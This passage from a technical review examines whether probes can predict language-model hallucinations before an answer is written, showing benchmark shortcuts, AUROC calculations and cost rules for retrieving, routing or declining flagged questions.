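Some predictors seem robust because they can pass the test without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for such shortcuts in six hallucination-detection benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks supply ready-made right and wrong answers instead of having the model write its own. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity between the answers' texts had an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model.

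This text score uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. It shows that right and wrong answers differ in wording, but not that a particular detector relies on the difference. A second, more direct test used DRIFT, a probe Hussain and Kantarcioglu had built to read the activations of the response. It is unrelated to the question-reading detector of the same name from Bhatnagar and colleagues. The probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

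Their other findings are harder to interpret. They conclude that no method does much better than chance on RAGTruth, with every AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results include an AUROC of 0.78 for a method that compares ten sampled answers. They also treat HaluBench as free of text shortcuts, although the text score reaches 0.77 on it. The drop on HaluEval is stronger evidence, since only the source of the answers changed.

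A predictor that reads only the question can't exploit the wording of the answer, but it can use other shortcuts, such as recognising which benchmark a question comes from. One of Zhou and colleagues' assessors seems to have done this. For example, suppose researchers pool an easy dataset with a hard one. Each has 1,000 questions, and the model gets 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones wrong. A predictor learns to recognise the dataset and gives every hard question the same high score and every easy question the same low score. Its AUROC within either dataset is 0.5.

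In the pooled data there are 700 failures, 600 of them hard, and 1,300 successes, 900 of them easy. The chance that a random failure is hard and a random success is easy is 600/700 × 900/1,300 ≈ 0.59. In another 36% of pairs both questions come from the same dataset, so they tie and count as half:

AUROC ≈ 0.59 + 0.36 / 2 = 0.77

A predictor with no information about individual questions therefore scores about the same as many probes. It has some use if the company's users also ask a mix of easy and hard kinds of question, but a short table of failure rates by topic would work as well. Bhatnagar and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting results for each dataset separately, even for a detector they trained on all four. The problem can still arise within a dataset such as MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects that may differ in difficulty.

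The probe might also use answer length as a shortcut. Lee and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 on their datasets, and that removing its influence changed the probe's score by at most 0.003. They also trained the probe on randomly assigned labels and got an AUROC of 0.50. A higher value would have meant that the procedure leaks information or fits noise. Both checks are quick, but the probe passed them and the same direction was still useless on answers that the model wrote itself.

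### What a credible claim should pass

Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes and found that no two studies had used the same combination of datasets to test robustness. Of these studies, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 61% left out a strong trained baseline. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both near and far shifts, including long and short answers, reusing earlier test sets and publishing failures. Pre-generation predictors need further checks because they have less information and may rely on different shortcuts.

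| Test | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Use only what is available before the first answer token | Borrowing accuracy from the answer |
| Grade answers that the model wrote itself | Detecting the style of ready-made answers |
| Compare with question length, word counts, an embedding-based assessor and, where there is an entity, page views | Using activations to rediscover what the text already shows |
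| Report each dataset separately | Recognising easy and hard datasets |
| Choose the layer and cutoff without the test data | Tuning the predictor to the shift it is supposed to survive |
| Test a new topic, a new format and a new task, including long answers | Mistaking a small shift for a large one |
| Report calibration, or accuracy at a fixed cutoff, after each shift | A good ranking with useless risk scores |
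| Count abstentions separately from false answers | Getting credit for questions the model would have declined |
| Repeat the test, without refitting, on the model's next version | A predictor that expires with an update |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues come closest to meeting these standards. Their probe reads only the question, they chose its layer using trivia alone, and they report results for each dataset separately, alongside those of an assessor. They also report accuracy at a cutoff fixed on trivia, which shows how often that cutoff fails. But all their questions have short answers, they count "I don't know" as an error, and they tested only one version of each model.

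## Acting on a flag by retrieving, routing or declining

A predictor only produces risk scores, even if it stays accurate on new data. To use them, a system needs a cutoff for flagging risky questions and a response to those it flags, such as looking up documents, passing the question to a stronger model or declining to answer. How much this helps depends on the predictor's accuracy, how common fabrications are and the drawbacks of each action.

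### What a flag catches

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, fabricates 800 of the answers (8%) and gets the other 9,200 right. Suppose also that the risk scores for the fabricated and correct answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, and that the cutoff flags 10% of the correct answers, or 920.

The AUROC then determines how many fabrications the cutoff catches. If the averages of the two groups are d standard deviations apart:

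AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two random scores, one from each group, varies more than either score does. For an AUROC of 0.80, d / √2 must be 0.84, so d is 1.19. The cutoff that flags 10% of the good answers is 1.28 standard deviations above their average, which is 0.09 above the average for fabrications. About 46% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the system catches 371 of the 800 fabrications. It also flags 920 good answers, so 29% of its 1,291 flags are correct.

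| AUROC | Fabrications caught | Flags that are right, if 8% of answers are fabricated | Flags that are right, if 4% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 38% | 23% |

The last column shows the results when the model improves and fabricates half as often. At an AUROC of 0.80, the cutoff still catches 46% of the fabrications, now 185 of 400, but it also raises 960 false alarms. Only one flag in six is correct, even though the predictor ranks questions as well as before.

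A lower cutoff catches more fabrications but makes each flag less reliable. If the system flags 30% of the good answers instead of 10%, it catches 75% of the fabrications. At the original 8% fabrication rate, 18% of its flags are then correct.

### When acting is worth the cost

If p is the risk that the model will fabricate an answer, a system should act when:

p × (cost of a fabrication) > cost of acting

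If a fabrication does $5 of harm and a check costs $1, the system should check every question with a fabrication risk above 20%. This requires calibrated scores, because ranking questions correctly by risk doesn't identify which ones exceed 20%.

The rule also shows when a flag is useless. In the example with an AUROC of 0.80, the risk of fabrication is 29% for flagged questions and 4.9% (429 in 8,709) for the rest. The flag therefore affects the decision only if acting does between 4.9% and 29% as much harm as a fabrication. Below that range the system should act on every question, and above it on none. The range narrows to between 7% and 17% for an AUROC of 0.65 and widens to between 3% and 38% for 0.90.

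This simple rule assumes that acting always prevents the fabrication and never does harm. In practice an action fixes only some fabrications and may spoil some good answers, so a better rule is:

p × (share fixed) × (cost of a fabrication) > cost of acting + (1 − p) × (share spoiled) × (cost of spoiling a good answer)

The main actions have very different costs.

| Action | Direct cost | Other costs |
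|---|---|---|
| Retrieve documents | A short delay and more text to process | Poor documents can turn a right answer into a wrong one |
| Use a stronger model | Often a fraction of a cent | The stronger model may fabricate too |
| Ask a person to check | Minutes of paid time | A longer delay |
| Decline | Almost nothing | The user loses any good answer the model would have given |

Zhang and Pei (2026) estimate in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that each call to an external search service takes 100 to 500 milliseconds. This delay is hardly noticeable for one search, but a research task may need hundreds of searches.

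*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) reports the price of using stronger models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The open model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort solves 51.8% of them for $0.13 per thousand problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solves 89.3% for $0.90. Each additional correct answer therefore costs about 0.2 cents. Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to gpt-oss-120b at high effort raises the price to $3.73 but solves only 89.5%, so each additional correct answer costs about $1.40.

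If a human reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes per question, each check costs $1, more than a thousand times the extra cost of using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Declining flagged questions often means losing good answers. If the system in the first example declined every flagged question, it would prevent 371 fabrications and lose 920 good answers, or about 2.5 good answers for each fabrication. This is worthwhile only if a fabrication does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a good answer does good. That may be true of medical advice but probably isn't true of a pub quiz.

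### Deciding when to retrieve from the question alone

Retrieval is the most studied of these actions. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested whether properties of the question can show when it is needed, without the language model having to assess its own uncertainty. They used 27 features in seven groups:

- how many facts a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) contains about the entities in the question
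- the entities' Wikipedia page views
- how often the entities appear in a large text collection
- how well the language model says it knows each entity
- the type of question, such as a comparison or a count
- whether the question takes one step of reasoning or several
- how relevant the retrieved documents are

Two of these groups use information beyond the question. The model's ratings of its own knowledge come from prompting it, although this can be done in advance for every entity in the graph. The relevance of the documents is known only after a search, so it can't be used to decide whether to skip that search.

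For each group, Marina and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether retrieval was needed. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the model, BM25 for search, and 500 test questions from each of six datasets. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, so the results don't distinguish fabrications from other wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Page views (share of questions retrieved for) | Best single group | Perfect decision |
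|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 (92%) | 49.8 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 (100%) | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 (15%) | 64.0 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 (84%) | 38.4 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (94%) | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (96%) | 10.6 | 16.4 |

Marina and colleagues correctly conclude that their features match methods based on the model's uncertainty with much less computation. On Natural Questions, the best uncertainty method scored 51.2 but needed almost twice as many calls to the language model. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so most differences between methods are noise. The difference between 49.8 for page views and 49.6 for always retrieving amounts to one question.

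But the features also do no better than a fixed policy. The page-view classifier retrieves for nearly every question on most datasets and rarely on TriviaQA, where retrieval lowers accuracy. It seems to have learned mainly whether retrieval helps on each dataset, which a designer could see by comparing the first two columns of the table.

A perfect decision beats the better fixed policy by 11 points on Natural Questions and almost 10 on TriviaQA, which is too much to be noise. Because the perfect decision retrieves exactly when the model's answer from memory is wrong, comparing its score with those of the fixed policies shows how often retrieval helps and how often it harms. On Natural Questions, retrieval corrects 60.8 − 44.6 = 16.2% of the answers and spoils 60.8 − 49.6 = 11.2%. On TriviaQA, it corrects 10.0% and spoils 12.6%. No real predictor could close the whole gap, because the perfect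 decision also benefits from lucky guesses that nobody could foresee, but one that closed half of it would clearly beat both fixed policies.

Combining the groups didn't help much. The combinations included the relevance of the documents, so a system using them has to search for every question anyway. It could also use the search predictors described earlier to decide whether the documents are worth reading.

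Methods that search several times per question did better on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The best of them scored 45.6, compared with 38.4 for the best group of features. It averaged almost three searches per question, so much of its advantage probably comes from searching for each missing fact rather than from a better initial decision.

### From page views to training-data counts

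The idea of retrieving only for obscure subjects goes back to Mallen and colleagues' work on PopQA. According to *When to Retrieve* (Labruna, Campos and Azkune, 2024), their system retrieved documents when the subject's page views fell below a fixed threshold, which worked better than retrieving for every question.

Labruna and colleagues used training instead of a threshold. They recorded which questions Llama 2 7B got wrong and trained it to respond to such questions with a special token that triggers a search. The version trained on SQuAD searched for 84% of PopQA's questions. It got 38.2% of all the questions right, compared with 36.6% for a model trained to use documents every time. On the questions it answered from memory, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 58% when given documents. The model could therefore identify questions for which retrieval did more harm than good, but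 there were few of them, so the overall improvement was small. Accuracy was about the same as with the page-view threshold.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the training data instead of page views. Before the model answers, the system extracts the entities in the question and counts their mentions in the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2. It retrieves documents if the average count is below 1,000. With an index, each count takes milliseconds, but the index occupies about 28 terabytes of disk.

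On 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, OLMo 2 7B got 20.1% right without retrieval and 23.7% right when it always retrieved. When it used only the check on the question's entities to decide whether to retrieve, it got 27.6% right and retrieved for 76% of the questions. If the systems were otherwise identical, the gain of 39 correct answers over constant retrieval came entirely from the roughly 240 questions for which the system didn't retrieve. This is better evidence for a frequency flag than Marina and colleagues found on the same dataset, where neither page views nor text counts beat constant retrieval. But the entity check was tested on its own with only one model and one dataset.

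Averaging the counts is also risky. If a question mentions France and an obscure film, France will make the average high even if the model has learned nothing about the film.

The complete system reached 32.7% by also checking each sentence as the model wrote it. If two entities in a sentence never appeared near each other in the training data, the system searched for evidence and had the model rewrite the sentence. Removing this check lowered the score by 5.1 points, and removing the check on the question lowered it by 2.5. The system also worked with models whose training data are secret. Using OLMo 2's data as a substitute, it raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on the same dataset from 50.1% to 59.7%.

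Min and colleagues' results show that unnecessary searches can lower accuracy. On HotpotQA, searching after every sentence reduced OLMo 2 7B's accuracy to 14.5%, from 22.6% with no retrieval. They still argue for retrieving when in doubt, because an unnecessary search takes only a little time while a missed fabrication leads to a wrong answer. Under the cost rule, this argument would justify a very low cutoff, but it leaves out the possible loss of accuracy.

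Commercial models can already decide when to search the web, but searching doesn't always help. With its built-in search tool, GPT-5-chat got 19.8% of the HotpotQA questions right, compared with 37.7% without it. Min and colleagues think that the search returned noisy results and that the tool isn't designed for such complex questions.

### Different reasons for a flag

The best action depends on why the model is likely to be wrong. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) compares two questions about football coaches. The training data may contain almost nothing about the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small club, so the model has to look up the name. The data contain many names for Chelsea's coach because the club has changed coaches often, and more reasoning might help the model choose the most recent one.

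Dey and colleagues propose two probes on the model's activations, one to estimate how often the fact appears in the training data and the other to estimate how evenly the data are split between competing answers. A high score on the second would trigger more reasoning instead of a search. The probes would estimate training-data counts without a 28-terabyte index, but Dey and colleagues haven't yet tested them. In their preliminary experiment, using semantic entropy to decide when to retrieve raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions by 3.3 points over always retrieving. Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers, so this result doesn't show that the question alone is enough to make that decision.

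Much other recent work waits until the model has started to write. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) measures uncertainty over the first few tokens of a draft answer. Zhang and Pei's system predicts during the answer that the model will soon need a document and starts the search in advance, which reduced the total response time by up to 43.5%. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) trains a system to decide at each step of reasoning, with a reward that subtracts the costs of searching:

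reward = F1 of the answer − λ₁ × (number of searches) − λ₂ × (time spent searching)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid a search or a second of delay, so this is another form of the cost rule.

Waiting to decide whether to search has an advantage on multi-step questions, because the need for a particular fact may become clear only partway through. On maths problems, *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that adding documents to every question often lowered accuracy, while letting the model decide when to search raised it by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500. The model was most accurate when it chose not to search, so its decision was a sign of whether it could solve the problem.

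Flagging a question before answering it still has the advantage of speed. Chen and colleagues used Internal Confidence, their score from a single pass over the question, to decide when Phi-3 should retrieve documents for TriviaQA. They found a cutoff that avoided some searches without lowering accuracy. The score's AUROC there was only 0.65, which suggests that even a weak predictor can save money by identifying some questions that don't need retrieval.

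### Routing hard questions to another model

Routing means choosing which of several models will answer a question. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that routers that choose by a question's difficulty usually do so before any model answers.

Milios and Pal's router applies the cost rule directly. For each model m and question x, it estimates the chance of a correct answer, p, and the cost of generating the answer, c, and chooses the model with the highest value of:

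V × p(m, x) − c(m, x)

The router scores each model by multiplying its chance of success by V, the value of a correct answer, and subtracting the model's cost. Suppose a cheap model has a 60% chance of success and costs 0.013 cents, while a better one has a 90% chance and costs 0.09 cents. If V is 1 cent, the cheap model scores 0.587 and the better one scores 0.81, so the router chooses the better one. If V is 0.1 cents, they score 0.047 and 0, so the router chooses the cheap one.

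The cost is hard to know in advance because reasoning models write much longer answers to some questions than to others. On LiveCodeBench, the 90th percentile of a single model's answer lengths can be 11 to 121 times the 10th. Milios and Pal therefore predict both success and length from the activations of one small model, which reads the question but doesn't answer it. On LiveCodeBench, their router achieved 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at 49% of its cost, while a router that assumed a fixed length for each model needed 69%. Predicting length reduced the cost by 9% to 33% on eight of nine datasets and by almost nothing on the ninth.

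In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) built a router that uses a separate probe for each model. On the maths benchmark MATH, it matched the best single model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, it matched the best model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, one small model was as accurate as the most expensive one, so the cheapest good choice was to send it all the questions, which requires no prediction for individual questions.

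The probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. For gpt-oss-20b on maths, the AUROC of a linear probe was 0.78 at low reasoning effort, 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's own accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still there in a more complicated form. A probe fitted to quick answers may therefore not work when the same model reasons for longer.

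Routers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested routers on benchmarks left out of their training. They scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalties. One common method embeds the question, finds the 100 most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on those.

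| Routing method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Similar questions, by text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Similar questions, by a language model's activations | 0.701 | 0.773 |

With text embeddings, the router did no better than always using one model. Most of the similar questions came from a single training benchmark that resembled the new one in topic or format but was often a poor guide to which model to use. The same routing method gave better results with activations from Qwen2.5 7B in place of the embeddings.

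These routers are designed to get more correct answers for less money, which isn't the same as preventing fabrication. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also many more wrong ones. A router that values only correct answers would prefer Fable, but if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Carbon is the better choice because its net score is higher. To take this into account, a router would have to predict false answers and abstentions separately and subtract the expected harm:

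V × P(correct) − H × P(false) − cost

H is the harm done by a false answer. This rule makes declining another option for the router, with a value of zero, so the system should decline when every model's score is negative.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. Ashok and May (2025) describe it in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, where they use probes on the prompt to give early warnings of what a model will do.

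Suppose a probe estimates the probability of two outcomes, "fabricates" and "doesn't fabricate". The researcher applies it to 99 past questions and scores each as 1 minus the probability the probe gave the actual outcome, so a high score means a bad prediction. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If the cutoff is 0.35, the system lists every outcome with a probability of at least 0.65 for each new question. It can never list both outcomes, and if neither reaches 0.65, it makes no prediction.

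The list is guaranteed to contain the actual outcome at least 90% of the time, however bad the probe is, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 lowest, in which case the list includes the actual outcome.

The guarantee can be almost worthless for rare events. If a model fabricates 8% of its answers, a system that always predicts "doesn't fabricate" is right 92% of the time, so it satisfies the guarantee without catching any fabrications.

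A designer can instead compute a cutoff from past fabrications alone, so that each new fabrication has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. But with a weak predictor, this guarantee means flagging many good answers too. In the first example, with an AUROC of 0.80, the system would have to flag 54% of the good answers to catch 90% of the fabrications, and only 13% of its flags would be right.

Ashok and May present the standard guarantee but choose their cutoff differently. They take the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on the validation data are right, and make no prediction below it. This is a sensible way to get reliable warnings, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. If only 40 validation questions are above the cutoff and 36 predictions are right, the 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Searching for the lowest cutoff that passes also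 favours cutoffs that reached 90% by chance. In one of their tests, which predicted whether a model would follow a required format, accuracy was as low as 84%.

The probes were useful for predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would abstain. They made confident predictions for more than 44% of the questions in SelfAware and 15% of those in KUQ, and over 90% of these predictions were right. Such predictions could help estimate the second factor in fabrication, whether a model that lacks the answer will answer anyway. However, the probes may have relied partly on the word cues in these two datasets.

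Ashok and May's probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Choosing a cutoff carefully can't fix this; it can only make the system withhold unreliable predictions.

The standard guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because a new question's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose a company sets the cutoff of 0.35 on trivia and then opens the system to legal questions. If 30% of the legal questions have scores above 0.35, the list will contain the actual outcome only 70% of the time. The probe's output wouldn't show this, so the company has to grade some answers to legal questions and compute a new cutoff. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all questions, so the list could contain the actual outcome 95% of the time on common topics but only 60% on rare ones.

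Ashok and May's results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that confidence can be misleading in this way. They used probes to predict a model's final answer to classification questions, so that the model could skip its written reasoning when the probe was confident. On familiar datasets, this saved 65% of the computation on average and slightly raised accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, it saved 81% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The second test covered fewer kinds of task, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a warning system should rely on early predictions less often when questions are unfamiliar, and this one skipped the reasoning more often.
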